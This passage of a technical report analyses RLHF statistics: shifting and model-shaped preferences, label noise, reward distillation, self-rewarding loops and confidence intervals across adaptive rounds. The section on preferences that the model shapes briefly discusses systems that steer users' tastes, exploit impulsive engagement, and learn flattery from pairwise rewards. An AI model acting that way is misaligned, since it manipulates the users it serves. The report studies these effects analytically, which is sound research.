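Even if a population has a single reward parameter, it may change between rounds. Suppose the reward advantage of one response is +1 during five rounds and −1 during the next five. A fit that weights all ten equal-sized batches equally converges to 0, which was not the true value in any round. If each round counts half as much as the one after it, the estimate is −0.93, but the weighted data carry only about as much information as three equally weighted batches, so the standard error is 1.8 times that of the equally weighted fit.

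*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2024) builds this weighting into DPO. When the developer wants the preferences at time T, a comparison from time t has weight γ^(T−t−1). The paper lets the true parameter move in any way, as long as its total movement over the whole period is at most B. With the best γ, the bound on lost reward is of order d·√B·n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. This result requires data from every period and a known B.

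In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the source of the labels switched from one reward model to another partway through 100 time steps. Weighted DPO predicted the new labels up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO when most labels changed and the switch came late. Without a switch, the two methods did about equally well. All the drift was artificial, so the tests show that the method can follow a change, but they don't measure how fast annotators' preferences change in practice. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) applies a similar decay within a single conversation, where a user's intentions may shift from one turn to the next.

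Guarantees for changing preferences also depend on what the trained policy is compared with. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) bounds how well self-play, in which a policy trains against itself, performs when the preferences differ at every step. With a well-chosen step size, no fixed policy at a KL divergence of 1 from the starting policy can beat the sequence of trained policies more than about 51% of the time on average over 10,000 steps. But a fixed policy is a weak comparison when preferences keep changing, so the trained policies could meet this bound and still lag behind current preferences.

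### Preferences that the model shapes

The hardest case is when the model itself changes people's preferences. In Hardt's feedback model, the labels lean towards the deployed model, but there is still a stable signal to recover. Suppose instead that people come to like whatever they see most. Two responses start out almost equally good, and seeing one of them with probability p shifts its reward advantage over the other to 0.5·(2p − 1). If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β = 0.1, an initial advantage of 0.01 grows to 0.02, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.32 over the next four rounds, and the response ends up with 99% of the probability. If the initial advantage is −0.01, the other response ends up with 99%.

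Every refit in this example can be perfectly accurate. The final policy looks almost optimal by the tastes people hold at the end, although an accident at the start determined those tastes. More comparisons can't settle whether the developer should serve the original preferences, the current ones or those the model will produce. Son and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2024), who set out several such goals. Son and colleagues' method prioritizes present preferences, and then serves future users with a model fixed to past ones.

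A model can also learn the wrong thing while people's interests stay the same. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, studies users who choose deliberately whether to engage with content but decide on impulse how long to stay. If tempting content holds them for ten minutes and useful content for five, they must refuse the tempting content more than half the time before a system that maximizes engagement stops recommending it. Only users who plan far enough ahead find that worthwhile, and the others end up following the system's objective. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, reduces how far ahead users need to plan. This is a theoretical result about engagement, but a person who rewards flattery in pairwise comparisons poses a similar problem for RLHF.

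### When one reward is still a useful summary

Defenders of a single reward can reply that a model serving everyone needs some compromise, and that giving each response a number is a convenient way to express one. Shirali and colleagues accept a version of this, but they treat the policy as a tool for making decisions and warn against reading it as a statement of what the population values.

Whether the fitted reward is a good compromise depends largely on the size of the disagreements. If the gaps in the 70/30 case were a tenth as large, −0.1 and +0.4, the average would be 0.05 and the fit would converge to 0.048. The logistic curve is nearly straight over such a short range, so averaging choices is almost the same as averaging rewards. Later rounds of RLHF compare more closely matched responses, which should help if each person finds them close. It doesn't help if the responses are close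 only on average because strong opposing views cancel out.

How much a cycle matters again depends on its size relative to β. If the cyclic part of U is small, RLHF, Nash learning and the Markov chain all give nearly the same policy, and the developer can safely ignore the cycle when β is moderate. The same cycle matters more as β falls. Slow drift is tolerable if tastes change little over the period that most of the developer's labels come from.

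The reply is weakest when a minority has much more at stake than the majority, as with a medical answer that is slightly tedious for most readers but vital for a few. Anonymous comparisons will then favour the majority's choice in every round, so the developer needs to know something about who the annotators are or how much each answer matters to them.

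## How label noise and label source limit the rate of learning

Even if annotators share one reward parameter and the reward model is correct, none of the guarantees so far establishes that the error in θ̂ falls faster than 1/√n. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) proves that the error can fall as 1/n if annotators always pick the response with the higher reward. Halving the error then takes twice as many labels instead of four times as many. Whether RLHF can reach this rate depends on how noisy the labels are and on who or what supplies them.

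### One parameter behind the responses and the labels

In this setting, the learner sees pairs of independent responses drawn from an unknown distribution p_θ*, with a preference label for each pair. A response's reward is the logarithm of its probability, so the better response in a pair is the more probable one, and the same θ* governs both the responses and the labels.

In the simplest case, a response is a single number from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ* and variance 1. Numbers near θ* are more probable, so the better response is the one closer to θ*. If a pair (a, a′) has midpoint m, the difference in reward is

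r(a) − r(a′) = (a − a′)·(θ* − m).

The responses alone provide information about θ*, since they cluster around it. Each response contributes one unit of Fisher information, so 1,000 pairs contribute 2,000 units, and the average of all the responses has a standard error of 1/√2000, or about 0.022.

Bradley–Terry labels add little to this. Each one contributes E[σ′(Δr)·(a − a′)²], or about 0.34 units, where Δr is the difference in reward. They lower the standard error from 0.022 to 0.021, as much as 17% more pairs would. In simulations with up to 10,000 pairs, Jourdan and colleagues found that adding noisy labels made the estimate worse, although the theory guarantees an improvement once the sample is large enough.

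### Deterministic labels and the nearest midpoint

Now suppose the annotator never makes a mistake. Then θ* lies above the midpoint if the larger number wins and below it if the smaller number wins, so each label rules out every value on the other side. After n labels, the remaining values are those between the nearest midpoint below θ* and the nearest one above.

If θ* = 0, the midpoints follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½, whose density at zero is 1/√π, or about 0.56. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, there are about 564 midpoints per unit of length near zero, so the nearest one on each side is on average 0.0018 away. The table compares this distance with the two standard errors.

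| Pairs | Responses only | Responses and Bradley–Terry labels | Nearest midpoint, deterministic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.0018 |
| 10,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0065 | 0.00018 |

The first two columns come from averaging, where errors cancel slowly. The last comes from taking the closest of n points, whose distance from the target shrinks at a rate of 1/n. Estimating the lower end of a uniform distribution from its smallest observation gives the same rate.

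To get the faster rate, the learner has to treat every label as a strict constraint. An ordinary logistic fit keeps the 1/√n rate even when the labels are perfect, because the value with the best overall score misclassifies a few pairs. Jourdan and colleagues instead take the average of the responses and, if it contradicts any label, move it to the nearest value that fits all the labels. When the responses are normally distributed, this move never increases the error. Any other value that fits all the labels also has the fast rate, and with 1,000 pairs there is a 95% chance that all such values lie within 0.0065 of θ*.

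### Conditions for the fast rate, and its limit

Jourdan and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities*, obtain the fast rate from labels that mark single responses as good or bad, so the rate does not require pairs. For example, if a response is good when it lies within 1 of θ*, the informative responses are those just inside or just outside the two boundaries. With 1,000 labelled responses, those near the boundaries confine θ* to within about 0.0021 on each side.

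The fast rate follows from three conditions. The label must change abruptly at a boundary, every change in the parameter must move that boundary, and a parameter change of size t must change the labels of a share of responses proportional to t. If the share is proportional to t^κ instead, the same argument gives a rate of n^(−1/κ). Pairwise labels can fail the second condition. With exponential distributions, smaller numbers are more probable for every θ, so the smaller of two responses always wins a comparison by probability, and the labels provide no information about θ.

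In the original setting, no method can achieve an error rate better than 1/n, up to constants. In the normal case, two candidate values that are ε apart disagree about a pair only if its midpoint falls between them, which happens with probability of about 0.56ε. With 1,000 pairs and candidates 0.001 apart, there is a 57% chance that no label distinguishes them. The responses themselves determine θ* only to within about 0.022, so they don't help either. Jourdan and colleagues extend this reasoning to a lower bound for more general distributions. Because a single contradictory label rules out a candidate completely, the KL divergence between the candidates is infinite and the usual proof techniques fail, so Jourdan and colleagues use a different distance that stays finite.

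With many parameters, the fast rate appears only after more pairs have been collected. For a normal distribution in d dimensions, the upper bound is of order d^(3/2)/n, while the responses alone give √(d/n). The upper bound is the smaller of these only when n exceeds about d², which is about 17 million pairs for d = 4,096. The lower bound is of order d/n, so the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of √d.

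### Why Bradley–Terry noise removes the fast rate

The error can still fall at the fast rate when the annotator makes random mistakes. Suppose the annotator picks the wrong response 10% of the time, regardless of how close the pair is. The best fit is the value that agrees with the most labels. In the normal example, there is a 79% chance that no gap between neighbouring midpoints fits the labels better than the gap that contains θ*. When another gap fits better, it is usually only a few midpoints away, so the error still falls as 1/n.

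Bradley–Terry noise is worse because it is greatest when two responses have nearly equal rewards, and the fast rate depends on those pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the pair with the nearest midpoint typically has rewards that differ by about 0.002, so the label favors the better response 50.05% of the time. The developer would need about 2.7 million labels on that pair for a majority vote to pick the better response with 95% reliability.

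With noisy labels, a shift of ε in θ* changes each label's probability by an amount proportional to ε, and the evidence from n labels grows as nε². With deterministic labels, the expected number of decisive labels grows as nε. Setting each quantity to about 1 gives estimation errors of order 1/√n for noisy labels and 1/n for deterministic ones.

Choosing the pairs well can't restore the fast rate. A Bradley–Terry label provides at most (a − a′)²/4 units of information, so if no two responses differ by more than D, the standard error after n labels is at least 2/(D√n). On-policy DPO's distance from its target shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, but only until it reaches a similar lower limit.

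Recruiting more consistent annotators may not reduce label noise, because the noise can come from differences between people. In one case that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes, every annotator has a fixed opinion about every pair. If a fraction p of the population prefers the first response, the label from a randomly chosen person is still random, and the average of m labels has variance p(1 − p)/m. This noise behaves like Bradley–Terry noise if p changes smoothly with the difference in reward.

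Noise on this scale is common in simulations. In one experiment from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels sampled from a Bradley–Terry model differed from those noiseless annotators would have chosen. The labels still followed the scaling trend that the paper predicts for noiseless labels, with a slightly looser fit, but its theorem for noisy labels guarantees the trend only with more comparisons.

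Clear preferences can still help a developer who only needs the best response. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, describe clarity by a number α between 0, which allows near-ties for first place on any share of prompts, and 1, the noiseless case. The loss from picking the response with the highest estimated reward is at most a constant times

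(mean squared reward error)^(1/(3 − 2α)).

If the mean squared error is 0.001, this quantity is 0.1 at α = 0, 0.03 at α = 0.5, and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. The reward estimate is equally accurate in all three cases, but a small error is less likely to change which response comes first when preferences are clear.

### Does the fast rate describe the limit of repeated rounds?

Jourdan and colleagues connect their setting to RLHF. In each round, a model trains on comparisons of the previous model's responses. If the model class contains the true distribution and the policy doesn't collapse onto a few responses, they expect this process to converge to p_θ*. Their setting would then describe the limit of the process, where responses come from p_θ* and labels depend on θ*. They consider that assumption unrealistic for offline data and don't claim that their estimator applies directly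 to training language models.

In a real loop, the developer already knows the distribution that produced the responses. In the factorized likelihood, the policy depends on θ̂ and not on θ*, so averaging responses from a policy centred on θ̂ only recovers θ̂. Each pair of responses therefore no longer provides the two units of information it did in the original analysis, and the label's 0.34 units are the only information left. With 1,000 noisy labels, the standard error is 0.054 instead of 0.021, even if the policy happens to be centred exactly on θ*.

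The result for deterministic labels still holds under this change because the interval between midpoints depends only on the labels. But the result requires midpoints near θ*. With 1,000 pairs, the nearest midpoint is typically 0.0048 from θ* if the policy is centred 1 away from θ*, and about 0.1 from θ* if the policy is centred 2 away.

Mode collapse is more harmful. If the policy's responses have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are centred 0.5 below θ*, all 1,000 labels will almost certainly favour the larger number. They show that θ* is more than about 0.23 above the policy's centre, but they set no upper limit.

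The loop also gives the developer an advantage if they can choose the pairs. The lower bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent pairs from p_θ*. The developer can place each pair's midpoint in the middle of the remaining interval, so that every deterministic label halves it. Twenty labels would reduce an interval of length 1 to about a millionth.

### When perfect labels hide the size of the reward

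With the KL penalty used in RLHF, even perfect labels can fail to identify the reward parameter. The reward is β·log[π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] plus a constant for each prompt, rather than log π*(a|x). Suppose π_ref is a normal distribution with mean 0, π* is a normal distribution with mean θ*, and both variances and β equal 1. The reward is then θ*·a plus a constant. If θ* is positive, a perfect annotator always picks the larger number, whether θ* is 0.1 or 10, so the labels reveal only the sign of θ*, however many are collected. Jourdan and colleagues list this case among those where their assumptions fail.

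Noisy labels reveal the size of θ*, because the worse response wins more often when the rewards are close. If θ* is 1, then 1,000 Bradley–Terry labels on pairs from the target policy give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.07.

The linear reward θ*·φ has the same limitation with any number of features, since doubling θ* doesn't change which response wins. Deterministic labels may still determine the direction of θ* quickly. With two features and 1,000 pairs whose feature differences are spread evenly over all directions, the labels narrow it to within about 0.2 degrees on each side. But they don't determine the length of θ*, which affects the target policy. For a fixed β, a developer who assumes half the true length gets the policy that the true reward would produce with twice the penalty.

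When the set of possible responses is small, even the direction may remain uncertain. In the wine-stain example, a perfect annotator ranks B above A and A above C. From this ranking we can infer only that correctness counts for more than detail and that both weights are positive. Jourdan and colleagues expect diminishing gains from labels in such cases and leave discrete distributions to future work. A language model's possible responses are also discrete, but vastly more numerous.

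### Labels from people, a reward model and the model itself

Developers often use a reward model instead of people to label preferences, and some have the language model judge its own responses. Both kinds of label can be much less noisy than human choices, but the guarantees then apply to estimating the preferences of the model that supplied the labels rather than those of people.

| Source of the labels | Target of the guarantee | How the error falls | Does a round add information about people's preferences? |
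|---|---|---|---|
| People who follow the Bradley–Terry model | θ*, if the reward model is correct | 1/√n | Yes |
| People who always pick the higher reward | θ*, if the winners determine it | 1/n | Yes |
| A fixed reward model that reports its scores | The reward model's own scores | 1/n, or exact recovery in the linear case | No |
| The language model's own probabilities | Its own most likely response | The chance of low confidence falls as 1/√n | No |

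### Copying a reward model

Reward distillation trains a policy to match a reward model's scores. The developer uses the reward model to compute the difference in score between two responses, then adjusts the policy until β times the difference in log(π/π_ref) matches it. DPO would use only which response won. Kim and colleagues describe distillation as fundamentally noiseless, since the learner receives the score difference directly.

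When the reward is linear, a reward model's scores make repeated rounds unnecessary. If the model scores the wine-stain answers A, B and C at 2, 2.5 and 0.5, then B − A gives a detail weight of 0.5, and B − C gives a correctness weight of 2. These two differences give the weights exactly, whereas 1,000 human comparisons of answers from the starting policy estimate them with standard errors of about 0.2.

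For more general policies, Kim and colleagues prove that the error after K rounds is at most a constant times the largest of three terms. The first falls as 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of pairs per round. The second shrinks exponentially with K. The third is the reward model's error under the target policy, which further distillation does not remove. The first term falls as 1/n only if the policy class can reproduce the scores; otherwise it falls as 1/√n.

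Suppose the reward model learned its weights from those 1,000 comparisons and overestimates the weight on correctness by 0.21. Distillation will copy that error exactly. All the data in later rounds comes from the reward model and random sampling, so it can't contain more information about θ* than the original comparisons did. To halve the typical error, the developer needs about 3,000 more human comparisons, however many times the policy queries the reward model.

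In their chat experiment, using scores did not obviously speed up learning. A distillation method that converts score differences into choice probabilities reached length-adjusted win rates of 37.9%, 41.4% and 44.0% over three rounds, one to two points behind on-policy DPO in each round. These figures measure the policy's performance rather than the error in θ̂, so they are a weak test of the theorem.

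Distillation can still improve a policy by bringing it closer to a reward model that is better than the policy's current behaviour. This fits the earlier experiments in which rounds without fresh labels beat offline DPO.

### When the model is its own judge

In the theory of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. Each round also uses the current model as the reference policy. With π_t as the model after t rounds, the closed form becomes

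π_{t+1}(a|x) ∝ π_t(a|x)^(1 + 1/β).

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 favours whichever response is already most likely. In the wine-stain example, that is the hot-water answer C, which starts at 60%. With β = 1 and no sampling error, its probability rises to 78%, 94% and 99.6% over three rounds, while the average true reward falls from 1.15 to 0.51.

By the standard of the theorem, this is a success, because failure there means that the final model isn't confident in its own most likely response. The probability of failure, for a confidence threshold of 1 − δ, is at most of order

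(1/(γδ√n))·[1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

ignoring logarithms. Here n is the number of pairs per round and T the number of rounds. κ₀ is the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the probability that the initial model gives its top response. The constant c is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives its top response, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up.

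More rounds can reduce this bound by at most half. The second term in the brackets, which Fu and colleagues emphasize, shrinks exponentially with T, but it is never larger than the first. This is because their definition of c includes the initial model, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The exact update does make a model more confident with every round, but the bound is weak evidence for their conclusion that repetition overcomes a poor start.

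Confidence is a useful reward when the model's most likely answer is correct. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a mathematics problem 40% of the time and spreads the remaining probability evenly over twelve wrong answers. With β = 1, the right answer's share rises to 84% after one round and 99.7% after two. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards of this kind outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. These rewards help the model use information it already has, but they add none about what people want. Fu and colleagues state that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference.

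According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), practical self-rewarding systems begin with a small set of human-written data that teaches the model to follow instructions and evaluate responses. The model then writes new instructions and judges its own answers to them. Its explicit judgement of an answer can disagree with the probability it assigns to that answer, so such a system could reject the hot-water answer even while producing it most often. The theorem doesn't cover this case, and the accuracy of the model's judgements about wool still depends on what it learned before the loop began.

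## Whether confidence intervals stay valid across rounds

A rate such as 1/√n describes how fast the error in θ̂ shrinks. A developer with one dataset also needs to know how large the error could be now, and usually reports a 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. Coverage is reliably 95% only if the errors centre on zero, follow a normal distribution and are as large as the standard error implies. An estimate can converge to θ* without meeting these conditions at any given sample size.

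### A consistent estimate with a misleading interval

Suppose annotators prefer a new style of answer to the old one exactly half the time, so the true reward gap is zero. The developer collects 100 comparisons and drops the new style if it wins fewer than 50. Otherwise the developer collects another 900 and pools all 1,000. In both cases the maximum likelihood estimate of the gap is the log-odds of the observed win rate.

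The developer drops the new style 46% of the time, and the estimated win rate in those cases averages 45.7%. In the other 54% of cases, the extra comparisons correct most of the early luck, and the estimate averages 50.4%. The overall average of 48.2% is too low because the developer collects more comparisons only when the early results are good, so estimates that start low through bad luck are never corrected.

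Larger batches shrink this bias but don't make the errors normally distributed. With 100 times as many comparisons in each batch, the typical error is a tenth as large, but the estimate is still too low about 70% of the time. Because the example is symmetric, the 95% interval still happens to cover the true value 95% of the time, but it falls entirely below the true value 3% of the time and entirely above it 2% of the time.

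Frequent checking also reduces coverage. Suppose the true gap is again zero, and the developer checks the results after each of ten equal batches, stopping as soon as the 95% interval excludes zero. The likelihood remains valid under this rule, but the final interval excludes the true gap 19% of the time.

### When the information doesn't settle

Lai and Wei's 1982 paper also gives a condition, called stability, under which the ordinary interval works in large samples. In preference data, the total information Jₙ is random because it depends on which pairs the policy produces. Sampling is stable if Jₙ stays close, in relative terms, to some sequence of nonrandom matrices Bₙ, so that Bₙ⁻¹Jₙ approaches the identity matrix. This condition is unnecessary when the developer chooses all the pairs in advance. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) explains that, in linear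 regression, the information then only has to grow without limit in every direction.

The condition comes from the approximation θ̂ − θ* ≈ Jₙ⁻¹Sₙ. The score Sₙ is a martingale, and a central limit theorem makes it nearly normal if its accumulated variance approaches a fixed value. This fails in the example with two styles, where the information equals that of either 100 or 1,000 comparisons, depending on the same luck that pushes Sₙ up or down. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) notes that such failures can produce mixtures of normal distributions. *Accurate Inference for Adaptive Linear Models* (2017) distinguishes the minimal assumptions needed for convergence from the stability needed for normal errors.

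Near-ties often cause trouble because, if a sampling rule always favours the option with the higher estimate, a tiny change in the estimates can redirect most of the data. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (Praharaj, Chang and colleagues, 2026) lists two popular bandit methods that don't converge uniformly to a fixed sampling policy: Thompson sampling, which acts on a random draw of the parameters, and ε-greedy sampling, which usually picks the option with the highest current estimate and occasionally picks at random. It names Boltzmann sampling, where an option's probability rises exponentially with its estimated reward, as a method that may converge.

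Some optimistic algorithms with the best possible worst-case regret fail the stability condition. However, *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) reports that optimism can make Thompson sampling stable.

The KL-penalized policy is a form of Boltzmann sampling, so its probabilities change smoothly with θ̂. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, β and π_ref stay fixed, and the comparisons keep adding information in every direction, then θ̂ approaches θ*, the policy approaches π*, and the information per comparison approaches a fixed matrix. This makes the loop stable in the long run. *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) uses a similar argument for other regularized algorithms. It states the stability condition in terms of selection probabilities, which these algorithms control more precisely than the number of times each option appears.

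A small β can greatly delay the point at which long-run results apply. In the example where the good response starts at 1%, the first 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.16. With β = 0.1 in the second round, 4.3% of the new pairs contain both responses if the first estimate is one standard error too low, but only 0.18% do if it is one standard error too high. The second batch therefore contains about 24 times as much information after the low estimate. Underestimates are thus corrected faster than overestimates, so the pooled estimate tends to be too high. At β = 0.25, the share of pairs containing both responses varies far less, so the ordinary interval is safer.

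### Intervals that hold at every round

A developer who plans ten equal batches can account for repeated checks by extending each interval 2.56 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. This makes the intervals about 30% wider, and all ten contain the true gap 95% of the time. The correction assumes that the batch sizes don't depend on earlier results.

The likelihood-ratio sets described earlier allow any sampling rule and any stopping time, but in the 1% example they were almost three times as wide as the ordinary interval. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) reports that intervals for linear models with d features and n observations generally widen by a factor of order √(d·log n) when nothing restricts how sampling depends on past results. Stable sampling avoids this widening, which for 4,096 features and 100,000 observations is a factor of about 217, ignoring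 constants.

Praharaj and colleagues also describe estimators that reweight the observations so that the errors are normally distributed again, without requiring stability. The weights usually depend on the sampling probabilities, which a team may not have kept.

### Normal errors from dependent preference data

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*, prove that estimation errors can be asymptotically normal even when earlier preferences determine the next comparison. They study how to find which of several language models answers each prompt best, where each model has its own weights on the prompt's features. In this report's notation, θ* contains all these weights, and φ(x,a) places the prompt's features in the positions that correspond to model a's weights.

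Their algorithm has two stages:

1. During the first T₀ steps, it compares a random pair of models with probability 1/t^α at step t. Otherwise it picks the model with the highest estimated reward for the current prompt and compares it with a random opponent.
2. After step T₀, it always picks the model with the highest estimated reward, again against a random opponent.

The final estimate uses the comparisons from both stages. Because the fit includes a penalty that shrinks the weights, a correction step subtracts the inverse curvature times the gradient of the log-likelihood loss. The corrected estimate's errors provably approach a normal distribution as the numbers of steps and models grow.

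The second stage stays informative under two assumptions. First, every model must be the best choice for a substantial and varied share of prompts, so that picking the current favourite still produces data about every model. This fails if some model is never the best. Second, prompts on which the top two models nearly tie must be rare, so that a small estimation error changes few choices. As the estimates improve, the set of prompts assigned to each model then stabilises, and so does the information those prompts provide.

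In simulations with five or ten models, coverage approached 95% as comparisons accumulated. The algorithm explored for 200 of 500 steps, but for the five-model simulation the theorem requires T₀ to exceed a large constant times 1.6 billion, so the proof does not guarantee the simulated result. Constant exploration gave the smallest estimation error but much higher regret, while picking the favourite from the first step did badly on both measures. GPT-4 supplied the preferences in an application to 100 anatomy questions, so coverage on human choices remains untested in this work.

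Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that annotators share one reward parameter θ* but differ in how closely their choices follow it. The log-odds of a choice are s(x̃)·θ*·Δφ, where s is an unknown function of the annotator's background x̃. An annotator with a negative s tends to choose the worse response. An alternating algorithm estimates θ* and s together, and the standard errors allow for uncertainty in both. In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, the 95% intervals covered the true parameters 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time.

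The theory behind these confidence intervals assumes independent comparisons from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply to adaptive sampling. A developer could use the intervals for a single round by treating that round's policy as fixed, but not for data pooled across rounds whose policies depended on earlier labels.

The published interval for the reward difference between two answers also uses the wrong variance. It adds the variances of the two estimated rewards as if their errors were independent, but both errors come from the same θ̂. The correct variance is that of Δφ·θ̂, where Δφ is the difference between the answers' feature vectors. If the two feature vectors are opposite, the published formula gives half the correct variance.

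In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues describe inference that handles adaptive data and varied annotators as largely an open problem.

### How one round inherits another's error

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, study loops in which each deployed model changes the data used for the next fit. In their setup, the developer refits the model each round on n new observations and discards the old ones. Their results allow the model to be misspecified and describe how uncertainty carries over from one round to the next.

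Let θ_k be the parameter that k refits would produce with unlimited data, so θ_{k+1} = T(θ_k), where T is the refitting map. The actual estimate θ̂_k differs from it because each batch is finite. The next error has two parts:

θ̂_{k+1} − θ_{k+1} = [θ̂_{k+1} − T(θ̂_k)] + [T(θ̂_k) − T(θ_k)]

The first bracket is the sampling error from the latest batch. The second is the previous error after passing through the refitting map. For small errors, it is about T′(θ_k)·(θ̂_k − θ_k), where the derivative T′ measures how sensitive the next estimate is to the current one.

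Gao and colleagues prove that √n·(θ̂_k − θ_k) approaches a normal distribution at any fixed round. Its covariance W_k follows the recursion

W_{k+1} = T′(θ_k)·W_k·T′(θ_k)ᵀ + F_k,

where W₀ = 0 and F_k is the covariance from fresh sampling alone. The ordinary interval uses only F_k, so it is too narrow whenever the inherited term is large.

### What preference data inherit

For preference data and the closed-form policy, their general formula for the derivative becomes

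T′(θ) = H⁻¹·E[(P(a preferred to a′) − σ(T(θ)·Δφ))·Δφ·gᵀ], where g = (φ(x,a) + φ(x,a′) − 2φ̄(x))/β.

H is the curvature of the loss at the new fit, and φ̄(x) is the policy's average feature vector. The vector g describes how the chance of sampling a pair changes with θ. The difference in the first bracket is the fitted model's error in predicting the choice.

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, this error is zero for every pair, so T is constant and the new estimate does not depend on the previous one. If the model is misspecified, some errors are nonzero, and a change in the policy shifts the next estimate. This shift is larger when the penalty is weak because g contains the factor 1/β. In the length example with β = 0.1, the formula gives −4.3 at the stable point, which matches the slope found earlier.

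The zero result also requires that the labels not depend on the deployed model. In the earlier case where annotators' log-odds were θ*·Δφ + 0.5·θ̂·Δφ, a Bradley–Terry model fits every round perfectly, but half of each round's error carries over to the next round.

A regularization penalty causes a smaller problem. The theorem needs a penalty such as (τ/2)·‖θ‖² because pairs of identical responses add no curvature. This penalty shrinks the estimate more when informative pairs are rare. In the 1% example with τ = 0.001, the estimate of a true advantage of 1 converges to 0.80 on pairs from the reference policy and to 0.99 on pairs from the target policy at β = 0.25. T is therefore not constant, even though the preference model is correct.

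### A loop with sensitivity 0.8

Suppose there is one parameter, each batch alone would give an error variance of v, and T′ is 0.8 in every round. The variance is v after the first refit, 0.64v + v = 1.64v after the second, and about 2.05v after the third. It converges to the solution of W = 0.64W + v, which is v/0.36, or about 2.8v.

The true standard error is then 1.67 times the one from a single round. A nominal 95% interval that ignores inherited error extends only 1.18 true standard errors on each side, so it covers θ_k about 76% of the time. Coverage is already down to 87% in the second round and 78% in the sixth. Larger batches don't improve coverage, because they reduce the fresh and inherited variances in the same proportion.

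| Size of T′ | Long-run variance, relative to one round | Coverage of a 95% interval that ignores inherited error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 94% |
| 0.57 | 1.5 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 61% |

The recursion squares T′, so its sign doesn't affect the variance. In the length example with β = 0.5, T′ is about −0.88 at the stable point, so the long-run variance is 4.4 times the per-round variance and coverage is 65%.

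An estimate that inherits error from earlier rounds can still have lower variance than a full refit. Gao and colleagues derive a similar recursion for a developer who takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and each step moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the new fit, 80% of the old error carries over. The long-run variance is again 2.8 times the variance from the latest step alone, but only a ninth of the variance from a full refit, because small steps average the noise over many rounds.

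All these intervals are for θ_k, the point the loop would have reached with unlimited data. To cover the stable point, the developer must widen them by a bound on the distance between θ_k and the stable point. If each round removes only a fifth of the remaining distance, 26% of the initial distance is left after six rounds, and getting below 0.1% takes 31 rounds.

### Coverage experiments

Gao and colleagues tested the recursion in four settings, with 10,000 simulated runs of each. Two involved a fictional lender whose interest rates affect who applies for loans, one used a simulator fitted to data on school interventions, and one used a language-model router. The middle two columns of percentages give coverage of θ_k at a late round. The final column gives the share of first-round intervals that contained the stable point.

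| Setting | Size of T′ | Ignoring inherited error | Using the recursion | First-round interval, for the stable point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 94.8% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 88.8% | 94.7% | 4.4% |
| School interventions | 0.13 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 80.4% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |

In the second setting, the scalar formula predicts 89% coverage for an interval that ignores inherited error, close to the observed 88.8%. In the other settings, feedback is so weak that the correction hardly matters. The first-round intervals failed because the loop had not yet approached its stable point, not because they ignored inherited error.

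The routing experiment used a frozen Qwen2.5-1.5B model with a fast mode and a slow mode. The slow mode reasoned before answering mathematics problems and took a vote among five answers to commonsense questions. For each question, a router with five parameters drew five modes at random, with each mode having at least a 10% chance on every draw, and the experimenters took a stored response for each draw. They scored each response on correctness minus a small penalty for length, and the mode of the highest-scoring response became the label for training the router. Each round used 10,000 questions.

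After 55 rounds, the intervals from the recursion covered θ_k 94.74% of the time, compared with 94.71% for intervals that ignored inherited error. Intervals widened to cover the stable point did so 98.61% of the time, more often than intended, because the widening is conservative. At the stable point, the router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, and average utility was 0.500, compared with 0.483 under an even split.

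A fixed formula chose every winner in this experiment, so no person compared responses, and the language model never changed. The result supports the recursion in a loop built around real model outputs, but it doesn't show how much error carries over from one round of RLHF to the next.

### What a developer would have to log

Most of the calculation uses ordinary records. To compute H and F_k, the developer needs the prompt, both responses, the label, the round and the feature vectors used in the fit for every comparison. The developer also needs each deployed θ̂_k, the values of β and π_ref, any regularization penalty, and a list of the batches used in each fit. The recursion above applies only if each fit used a single fresh batch, since pooled batches have correlated errors that require extra terms.

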